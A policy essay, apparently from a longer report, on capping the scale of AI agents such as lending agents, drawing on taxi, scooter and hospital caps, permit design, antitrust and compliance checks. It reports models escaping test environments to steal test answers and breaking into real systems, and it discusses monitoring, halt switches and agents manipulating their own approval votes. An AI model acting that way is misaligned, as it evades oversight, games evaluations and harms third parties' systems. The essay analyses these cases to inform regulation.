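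In 1937, a New York law fixed the number of yellow taxi permits, called medallions. There were still only about 13,600 in 2014, when one could cost more than $1 million. Uber and Lyft, which did not need medallions, then took many of the taxis' passengers. By 2018 some medallions sold for less than $200,000, and thousands of drivers had loans they could not repay. The cap had protected medallion owners from competition by other taxis, but the law did not cover the new services. A cap on "AI lending agents" could fail in a similar way if banks moved the work to software outside the definition.

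#### Scooter fleets that grow with performance

Cities have tried more flexible caps on rental scooters. San Francisco allowed two companies, Scoot and Skip, to run 625 scooters each from October 2018. After six months, the city could double the total to 2,500 if it was satisfied with the companies' record on matters such as safety, parking and service to poorer districts. City officials said that complaints about blocked pavements fell because locks made riders attach scooters to a rack. Although Skip already held a permit, it did not get one when the city awarded the next permits in 2019.

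In Portland's trial the same year, riders took about 700,000 trips in four months under a cap of roughly 2,500 scooters. In the city's survey, 34% of local riders said they would otherwise have driven or taken a taxi or ride-hail car for their last trip. Hospitals and clinics recorded 176 scooter injuries, about 5% of all traffic injuries in the period. The companies put fewer scooters in the poorer eastern part of the city than their permits required. The trial could not show whether 5,000 scooters would have been worse, because the city never tried that many.

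When a cap depends on performance, the choice of measure matters. Santa Monica tied the size of each company's scooter fleet to the number of rides per scooter per day. This stops companies from leaving unused scooters all over the city, but the number of rides measures demand rather than injuries, and a company can raise it by cutting prices. A lending cap that rose with the number of satisfied borrowers would have a similar fault, because it would ignore the people the agents rejected.

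Performance-based caps do not always satisfy the public either. Paris limited scooter rental to three companies with 5,000 scooters each, and set rules for parking and speed. In April 2023, 89% of voters in a referendum chose to ban rental scooters, although fewer than 8% of those eligible took part. The companies had to remove their scooters by September.

#### Certificates of need for hospitals

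In about 35 American states, a hospital must prove that its area needs a new facility or certain expensive services before adding them. New York introduced this rule in 1964, and Congress pressed the other states to adopt it in 1974. The theory was that empty beds and idle machines raise costs, because hospitals find ways to fill and pay for them. Congress dropped its requirement in 1986 after seeing little sign of savings, but most states kept their laws.

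The economists Christopher Conover and James Bailey reviewed 90 studies in 2020. They found no settled answer on whether the laws change spending, quality or access to care, though they estimated that the costs exceeded the benefits. This is a disappointing result after more than 40 years of restriction, since the laws were mainly meant to lower spending.

Heart surgery is one of the better cases for the laws, because hospitals that operate more often tend to have better results, and a cap sends patients to fewer hospitals. Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2002 that 5.1% of older patients died after bypass surgery in states without such laws, compared with 4.4% in states with them, but the two groups of states may have differed in other ways. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad studied what changed when Pennsylvania let its law lapse in 1996. New surgery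 programmes opened, and more patients went to the better surgeons. They concluded that this gain roughly equalled the cost of the extra programmes, so removing the cap did little overall good or harm.

Certificate-of-need laws favour existing hospitals more clearly than they help patients. An existing hospital can usually oppose a newcomer's application, and American antitrust officials have criticised the laws for this reason for decades. If a regulator asked whether a region "needs" more AI lending agents, the largest banks would likewise have an opening to argue that it does not. A published limit that applies to everyone gives them less to argue about. Any cap also needs a provision for suspending it in an emergency, as many states suspended their certificate-of-need laws in 2020 so that hospitals could add beds for Covid patients.

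### Who gets the permits, and when the cap ends

Companies would lobby over a cap on agents because permits to use them could be worth a lot of money. Suppose a country has 10 million loan applications a year and lets agents decide 4 million of them. If a decision costs $1 with an agent and $40 with a loan officer, a permit for one decision is worth up to $39, and all the permits together are worth up to $156 million a year. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent right to that saving would be worth up to about $3.1 billion. If a government gives permanent permits to existing lenders, they gain that sum and have a strong reason to oppose any change.

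Auctions would let the public keep most of this money, which could go to loan officers who lose their jobs. Singapore has auctioned the right to own a car since 1990. Each certificate lasts ten years, and the government sets how many are available. The system has kept the number of cars under tight control, with almost no growth allowed since 2018. But a certificate has sometimes cost more than S$100,000, so cars go mainly to people with money. In an auction of agent permits, large banks could similarly outbid small ones. If the cap is meant partly to keep power from becoming concentrated, the auction also needs a limit on how many permits any one company can buy.

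Auctions also give the government a financial interest in scarcity. The New York Times found in 2019 that New York City had made more than $855 million from selling taxi medallions and taxing their resale, and that officials had promoted medallions as an investment while prices were far too high. Sending the revenue to a separate compensation fund would reduce that interest, but the fund's recipients would then want the cap to continue.

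Short permits do more to limit the damage. In the lending example, a one-year permit puts $156 million at stake in each round instead of $3.1 billion at once, and no driver or bank takes out a 20-year loan to buy something that expires in 12 months. But a bank will not invest much in agents it may have to switch off next year. Permits of three or four years, with a third or a quarter of them expiring each year, would be a reasonable compromise.

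An expiry date for the cap itself is weaker protection than it appears. New York's ride-hail pause had one, but the city's taxi commission kept the restriction in place after that date without having to show that it had reduced congestion. A better rule would end the cap unless a different body votes to renew it after an independent evaluation of the harm it was meant to prevent. Renewal would have been hard to defend in New York, where ride-hail cars became busier but traffic got no faster.

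Setting caps early would also help. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports a survey of 500 large companies by Infosys and HfS Research, in which only 16% had deployed agents across the whole enterprise and nearly 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. A cap of 60% on agents' share of decisions would not restrict most such companies today, so permits would have little value and nobody would yet depend on them. The regulator would have less evidence for its figure than in five years, but it could raise a cap that proved too low.

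## Who should decide, and how

Someone has to set a cap, judge the results of each stage and decide whether a moratorium should end. For lending agents, this could be one bank, all the banks together, a financial regulator, a legislature, or the borrowers and loan officers affected. Each would be good at a different part of the job. A bank can measure how often its agents wrongly reject people, but the decision to expand also depends on a moral question that measurement can't answer, which is whether saving up to $39 per decision is a good enough reason to put 400 loan officers out of work.

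### Five possible decision-makers

| Who decides | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Right to settle a moral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Best on its own agents, poor on effects elsewhere | Hours | Low, since it earns money from expansion | Only over its own restraint |
| Companies together | Good across the industry | Months, if the law allows an agreement | Low, and a joint limit may raise their prices | None over outsiders |
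| Expert regulator | Good if it can inspect | A day to stop, months to approve | Depends on who appoints and funds it | Only what a legislature delegates |
| Legislature | Limited, but it can call experts | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Lobbyists can sway it, but voters can replace it | Strongest, within its own territory |
| People affected | Best on what they gain and lose, weak on technical risk | Weeks to more than a year | Independent of the company, with interests of their own | Strong on what they must bear themselves |

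A bank needs nobody's permission to use fewer AI agents than it could. But when it uses more of them, it makes a choice for people who never agreed to it, so its lack of a public mandate matters.

Someone must be able to stop faulty agents within hours. Raising a cap can usually wait a few months. A legislature can take a year or two to decide why a limit should exist, because the reasons change more slowly than the technology.

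### What Anthropic and OpenAI did on their own

Two developers restricted themselves in 2026, which shows how far voluntary restraint goes under strong competition. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies should slow down enough to build AI safely but not stop. He also announced what Anthropic was doing.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (its internal numbers) from theft and to make the model more reliably do what its developers intend. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January, according to *Anthropic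 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable.

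These steps probably bought little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods.

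The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm either one. Researchers would lose little by waiting, because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

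Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland expects this to delay full automation of AI research by about two months. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two", far more than either estimate.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If six more generations of models remain before AI becomes dangerously capable, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total 84 days. This is a fair criticism of the size of the step, but Amodei called the offer an experiment, and Lifland sees some value in practising a method that a government could later require for longer periods.

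OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It did so after disclosing in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason: early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

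A research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the controls the company has since adopted. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also wants "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it admits that it cannot yet make these as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

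| Step | What it restricts | Does it limit scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | When the next model exists | No |
| Anthropic's release pause | Public access to new frontier models | Partly, since customers can still run any number of copies of older ones |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model in capability research | Yes, but for one use inside one company |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Training and testing of its strongest models | No |
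| OpenAI's release reviews | Movement from research to staff to the public | Partly, since they control who has access but not how many agents those people run |

None of these steps would slow the spread of lending or order-entry agents. A retailer could replace its entire customer-service staff with older models during the release pause. The companies were concerned about hacking, misuse and loss of control, and they chose restrictions that suit those concerns. Nobody should expect a developer to hold back sales to protect its customers' employees.

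It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or valued a reputation for caution more than the six weeks lost. Amodei argues that such a reputation can spread good practice. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but points out that a company that leads on safety by leading on capability also speeds up the race.

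### Why the companies' employees asked for government help

Many people building these models think voluntary restraint is not enough. In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warn that automated AI research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

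The statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said they wanted the option of a pause, with someone neutral to verify it, rather than a pause itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains why a company will not go first. Companies may all be safer if they slow down together, but one that slows down alone falls behind the rest.

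This concern is relevant to scale only because a limit on automated AI research would restrict how many agents do that work. It doesn't extend to agents in banks or shops, though banks face a similar dilemma when rivals use agents to cut costs.

### When companies agree among themselves

Competing companies could solve this dilemma by agreeing to a common limit, but antitrust law may forbid it. When Amodei proposed in September that developers coordinate on the pace of AI, he conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

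On 18 September, less than a week later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. American courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar statements or behaviour by competitors, so the plaintiffs may struggle if they have only essays and interviews. But the suit could discourage companies from discussing specific dates or limits, which they would need to do to make a slowdown work.

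Good intentions are a weak defence for restricting competition. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the association, holding that it could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

Agreements between developers to limit scale are more suspect than agreements on safety tests because they directly restrict sales. Suppose developers agreed to supply 20% fewer agents and prices rose by 30%. Their revenue would rise by 4% while their costs fell. Customers would have good reason to suspect a cartel, even if the developers wanted to protect jobs.

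Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is probably enough for sharing test methods or reporting incidents. It would be a poor basis for a cap on agents, because a company relying on it would risk a lawsuit over its main product.

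The Defense Production Act, an American emergency law, offers a middle course between guidance and a general antitrust exemption. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must approve the agreement and supervise the meetings. The government used this procedure for medical supplies in 2020, during the Covid pandemic. A similar procedure could let banks slow down together, but a public official would have to accept responsibility for the limit. That is an advantage, because borrowers harmed by the limit can complain to the official. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also favours combining collective action by developers with government intervention.

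### Regulators and legislatures

A legislature has the best claim to decide what people owe one another, but it is slow. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A commenter on a post by the AI Futures Project estimated that Congress and a new agency would need four to six years to produce an enforceable rule on the pace of AI, including 12 to 24 months for the agency to publish a draft, collect comments and answer them. Another commenter replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days.

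The evidence on whether legislatures can act quickly enough is mixed. Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but took about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy to reform corporate accounting. California's law on automated management will apply nearly two years after the governor vetoed an earlier bill. Two years is too long to wait to stop a faulty agent, but reasonable for a rule about who may dismiss workers.

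A legislature can work around its slowness by deciding the lasting questions in advance. For lending agents, it could choose the ethical ground for the limit, the measure of scale and the maximum share of lending that agents may handle, then let a regulator set the stages below that maximum. The regulator could act within a day, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did with Cruise, without having to decide for itself how much a loan officer's livelihood is worth.

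Without such a law, a regulator may lack the authority to act. The reader who expected a delay of four to six years also noted that no federal statute mentions dividing up compute or capping AI capability. Officials would have to stretch the emergency powers in the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote mainly to increase factory production, to cover restrictions on data centres. The courts might well reject that reading.

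A regulator's knowledge also depends on access. Companies can withdraw voluntary access when an audit might slow them down, so the law should also give regulators the power to inspect. Experts can then estimate how many dismissed officers will find comparable work, but they can't work out from that estimate how many would be acceptable.

### Letting affected people release the compute

"Resourced Authority", the scheme by Chandra and colleagues, would have the people an agent affects renew or withhold its permission at regular intervals. Each interval works as follows:

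1. An operator verifies that every participant is a distinct person. Participants hold a governance currency that is separate from compute. The agent holds none.
2. Before a deadline, each person may contribute currency either to authorise the agent or to halt it.
3. The operator adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the sum. If supporters give *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, their score is *S*⁺ = (√*x*₁ + √*x*₂ + ...)². The objectors' score, *S*⁻, works in the same way.
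4. The agent may run only if it stays within a certified safety limit, *S*⁺ reaches a minimum, and *S*⁺ exceeds *S*⁻ by a set margin. Starting an agent requires a larger margin than letting it continue.
5. If the agent passes, it receives a compute budget that grows with the margin, up to a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise.
6. After the run, auditors establish what happened, and people can challenge their findings. If the agent caused harm, its deployer loses a deposit, which goes to the objectors it harmed.

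Taking square roots gives broad support more weight than large contributions. Suppose five supporters give 4 each, for a total of 20, and one objector gives 36. The square root of 4 is 2, so the supporters' score is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while the objector's is 6² = 36. The supporters win by 64, although they contributed less. When everyone on one side gives the same amount, that side's score is its total contribution multiplied by its number of people, which here gives 20 × 5 for the supporters and 36 × 1 for the objector.

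The next table adds illustrative margins of 50 to start and 20 to continue, with a minimum support of 50.

| Supporters giving 4 each | Support | Objection | Margin | If the agent is off | If it is already running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 36 | 64 | It starts | It continues |
| 4 | 64 | 36 | 28 | It stays off | It continues |
| 3 | 36 | 36 | 0 | It stays off | It stops |

The two margins keep an agent from being switched on and off whenever one person changes sides. They also favour agents that are already running, since four supporters are enough to keep an agent running but not to start one. For a limit on scale, requiring the larger margin again for every budget increase would be safer.

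To continue the example, suppose each point of margin releases 1 million tokens and the safety ceiling is 50 million. A margin of 64 would release 64 million tokens, but the ceiling limits this to 50 million. At 10,000 tokens per loan application, the agent could decide 5,000 applications before it needed new permission.

The operator would issue the budget as a signed compute licence, a digital file that names the model, the amount of compute, the dates and the conditions. The chip itself would check the licence and stop when the budget or the time ran out. Chandra and colleagues note that whoever holds the key for signing licences has the real authority. They suggest giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent, or dividing it among representatives so that several must agree.

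#### Where the scheme breaks down

The formula gives a higher score to the same total when more people contribute it, so a contributor can gain influence by using fake identities. If the objector with 36 split it among nine false identities, each giving 4, the objection would score (9 × 2)² = 324, well above the supporters' 100. Splitting a contribution equally among *k* identities multiplies its score by *k*. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system prevents this. That system would also have to stop a company from giving its employees currency to contribute on its behalf, which is harder because the employees are real people.

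The agent may also influence the people who decide its future. A lending agent talks to thousands of applicants and could tell each of them how much faster loans have become. In the example, a sixth supporter who gives 4 adds 44 points to the score, raising it from 100 to 144. With 1,000 such supporters already, the next one adds about 8,000. Chandra and colleagues call this manipulation the central open problem. They would base compensation on verified outcomes instead of opinion and keep the agent's operation separate from its governance, but they do not claim that these measures are enough.

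The formula can also fail to protect minorities with a lot to lose. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each give 4 because they like quick decisions, while 50 loan officers each give 400 to save their jobs. The officers contribute 20,000 in total, five times as much as the borrowers. But the borrowers' score is 4 million and the officers' is 1 million, so the agent runs. The formula weakens large contributions to limit the influence of wealth, but it does so whether the objector is rich or desperate. A minimum level of protection for workers would have to come from outside the vote.

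The payment rules also give people who expect to lose a reason not to object, which could make the agent look more popular than it is. Everyone gets a refund if the agent is not authorised, but if it is, its opponents lose their contributions, which help pay for its compute and oversight. Compensation is available only to harmed people who contributed to the objection, so a wrongly rejected applicant who never heard of the vote would get nothing.

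Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme. They also consider it unsuitable where harm is diffuse, delayed or disputed, because nobody could settle the claims reliably. This excludes much of what lending agents might do, such as slowly destroying a profession. They think the scheme suits an agent that distributes electricity or other shared resources within a town, where the residents are known and everyone can see whether the power stayed on. It is much less suitable for consumer chatbots, which have no definable group of affected people.

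The evidence for the scheme is mathematical proofs about how rational people would behave under its assumptions, not trials with real participants. For lending, a citizens' assembly would be a better-tested way to involve the public. In 2016, Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider its abortion law. They heard experts and campaigners and recommended a change, which 66% of voters approved in a 2018 referendum. The process took about a year and a half, so it would suit choosing an ethical ground better than approving each stage.

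### Capture by industry and abuse by government

A public authority can end up serving the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for AI regulation, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, Congress tightened the rules in 2020. An AI regulator would face similar pressure to rely on companies, since they have most of the experts.

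In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against giving Amodei and his industry this power, even if his concern is genuine. Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Altman has said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' statement. The companies may be asking for rules because they know the risks, so this does not prove bad faith. But a leading company can also benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

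Governments can misuse the same powers. For example, an official could halt a bank's agents to punish its owner for supporting the opposition. Nolan writes that the American government restricted new models in the summer of 2026 with "few rules or transparency", and by October the administration had still not published its review framework. Lifland accepts that disputed judgments are unavoidable and that government control has "many huge problems", but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

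| Danger | Proposed safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Government or licensed outsiders test models, and outside assessors work inside the company | The outsiders may depend on the companies for future work |
| Capture | Companies remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules | Lawsuits do not help people whose jobs disappear lawfully |
| Capture | Federal law sets a minimum, and states may go further | A national bank may face 50 different caps |
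| Abuse | The law defines the procedure for blocking a model, and courts can review decisions | A company can use appeals to delay a justified stop |
| Abuse | One body tests and another decides | Decisions take longer |

Amodei supports all three safeguards against capture. His position on liability conflicts with "Resourced Authority", which would limit a deployer's liability to its deposit as long as the deployer stayed within its licence. Chandra and colleagues offer this protection so that companies will join. But if the deposit were $1 million and the agent did $50 million of damage, the victims would bear the other $49 million. A regulator that can make participation compulsory does not need to offer this protection.

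For limits on scale, capture is probably a greater everyday danger than abuse. In the earlier example, permits to use agents could be worth $156 million a year to a few banks, while the people harmed would be scattered and less organised. Abuse of these limits is easier to detect than abuse of secret tests of hacking ability, because journalists and courts can check a published count of loans against a published cap. Abuse is more dangerous in emergencies, when officials act before anyone can check their reasons. A short emergency stop that ends automatically unless the authority proves its case, such as the 14-day stop suggested earlier, would reduce that danger.

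Requiring everyone's consent to each expansion, as a guard against both dangers, could block most good proposals. If the bank's board, the regulator, the legislature and an assembly of affected people each independently approved 80% of good proposals, all four would approve only 41%. It would be better for the legislature to set the maximum and the regulator to approve each step below it. Affected people could force a public review within a fixed time, for instance by collecting enough signatures, and the bank could always choose to expand more slowly.

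## Checking compliance and stopping evasion

To enforce a cap on lending agents, an inspector has to know which agents are running, for whom, on whose computers and with what authority. A data centre's records may show that a customer ran 5,000 agents last week, but the customer can claim that they wrote marketing emails. A bank may correctly report that its agents decided 1,000 loan applications a day but leave out a subsidiary whose agents decided another 50,000. A regulator would therefore have to combine several sources.

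| Means | What it reveals | Cost in privacy | How far it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and identifiers | Who answers for an agent, and what it may do | Low for companies, high for people's personal agents | Required for trading algorithms in the EU, only recommended for AI agents in Singapore |
| Deployers' reports | Number and share of decisions | Moderate, since they describe applicants | American mortgage lenders already file similar ones |
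| Cloud providers' records | Which account used how much compute | Moderate, or high if they include content | Providers keep them for billing |
| Chip tracking | Where chips are and who holds them | Low for individuals, but commercially sensitive | Export licences, and optional location software |
| Outside assessors | How a company's agents behave and who controls them | High, since assessors see confidential material | Voluntary, at a few developers |
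| Incident reports | Failures the company has noticed | Moderate | Required of large developers in the EU and California |
| Powers to halt | Whether anyone can stop the agents, if officials test it | Low | New in the EU, and partly built inside OpenAI |

### Registers, identifiers and deployers' reports

Attaching an identifier to each decision is more useful than keeping a list of agents. Since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to name the algorithm that made the investment decision when they report a trade. An official who notices a suspicious pattern can trace it to one program at one firm. A loan decision could similarly carry a code for the bank, the model and the permission under which the agent acted, such as permission to refuse loans of up to $50,000. Because the code would be tied to a permission, nobody would have to decide what counts as one agent.

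A bank might leave the code off its agents' decisions. To prevent this, the law could treat every unlabelled decision as an agent's unless the bank shows that a person made it. Identifiers for personal agents are harder to justify. If the agent that books someone's medical appointments carried a permanent code, clinics, shops and advertisers could use it to track that person across the internet. A cap on lending doesn't require codes on personal agents, so the duty should apply only to businesses.

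The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides for a public database of high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. But the database does not record how many loans each system decides, so the inspector needs reports from deployers to get that number. Most of the larger American mortgage lenders already report each application to the government, and since 2018 they have had to name any automated underwriting system that evaluated it. If they also reported who made the final decision, the inspector could count the mortgage applications decided by AI. The public version of this data omits credit scores and rounds loan amounts, which is a reasonable model for protecting applicants' privacy.

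The inspector then has to check whether people made the decisions labelled "human". If a bank has falsely labelled 2% of them, a random sample of 150 files has a 95% chance of including at least one false label. The inspector can compare each sampled file with the reviewer's login times. With sampling, an official sees the finances of 150 applicants instead of all of them.

The less often inspectors catch breaches, the larger fines must be to deter them. In the earlier example, an agent saves a bank up to $39 per decision. If inspectors detect one excess decision in ten, the fine must be more than $390 for each one they detect. A bank that exceeded its allowance by 10,000 decisions a day could save up to $390,000 a day, so a flat fine like New York's $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement would not deter it.

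### Cloud records and chip tracking

Cloud providers already meter each account's use, but they often don't know who is behind the account. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an American rule in effect since 15 January 2026 makes customer identification and safeguards on remote access among the conditions for case-by-case approval of some advanced chip exports to China. A regulator could require the same identification from any provider that hosts lending agents. It would learn little about borrowers from usage totals, whereas the text that the agents read would include their salaries, debts and divorces.

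Inspectors can find a large training run from compute records much more easily than a lending operation. Under the earlier assumptions, processing 10 million loan applications takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. One chip doing 10^14 useful FLOP a second supplies about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Seven chips, which would fit in a single server, could therefore decide every loan in a medium-sized country. Even if each application took 100 times as many tokens, about 630 chips would be enough, and an inspector who looks only for heavy use of compute will miss an operation of that size.

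Chip tracking has the same weakness, but it can show roughly where the computers are. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Texas or Malaysia, but not which Texan data centre it is in. Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had built optional software to locate its chips. To learn what a chip is running, officials would need something closer to the signed compute licences proposed in "Resourced Authority".

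### Assessors inside the developers

Some facts about agents are visible only from inside a company, and outsiders began to gain that access in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, started with a pilot, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access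 and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would rather let a few outsiders see the evidence and publish their reasoning.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

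The first findings show how much the terms matter. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined for METR the company's conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. They had agreed to older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, though it made no redactions, and they relied entirely on its internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

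In November, METR had far more access, but readers could see less of its evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, which is much better than silent editing. But a regulator deciding whether to approve an expansion on the basis of such a report should receive the full version in confidence.

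Assessors can also disagree with a company about whether it has crossed its own threshold, so a threshold is a weak check when only the company may declare it crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

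Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic published its terms, and METR has since criticised the company, which counts against the idea that it is reluctant to do so. The objection about authority still holds. Anthropic compares the outside evaluators it hosts to the examiners whom governments place inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

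These reviews covered misalignment and the speed of research. Under a limit on scale, assessors would also have to check how many decisions agents make, and they would have to do this at thousands of banks instead of a few developers. Ordinary financial auditors could probably do most of that work, since it mainly involves comparing a reported count with the underlying records.

### Incident reports and the power to halt

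A company can report only the incidents it knows about. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests, because a faulty set-up had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company missed a fourth. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some with internet access, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

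The second search was thorough, but an outsider's request prompted the discovery. Anthropic's latest risk report also disclosed a gap in an automatic filter that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A regional bank has fewer resources than Anthropic, so it will miss such things too.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving officials the means to check. They think the state still needs to strengthen outside assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. People outside the company can supply some of that information. British regulators have set up a public form for complaints about AI agents. A similar form for lending would work only if banks told applicants that an agent had made the decision,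 because a wrongly rejected person may otherwise blame a loan officer.

Once someone notices a fault, stopping the agents can be quick. OpenAI's central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Agents deciding a million loans a day would make only about 400 more decisions in that time, but they would make more than 330,000 in the eight hours allowed for noticing a fault in the earlier rate-limit example.

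In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes because of faulty software, while staff tried to work out what was wrong. EU rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. A lending permit could include a similar requirement, with unannounced tests. OpenAI's switch covers only its own jobs, so it cannot stop a model that a bank has downloaded from someone else.

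### Four ways around a cap

#### Splitting deployments

A bank could divide its lending among 20 subsidiaries, each too small to need a permit. Regulators can prevent this by adding up everything under the same ultimate owner. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips does this by using the location of the headquarters of a customer's ultimate parent company. It also adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share work and data as one system. An operator might respond by keeping ten sites strictly separate, each just below the threshold.

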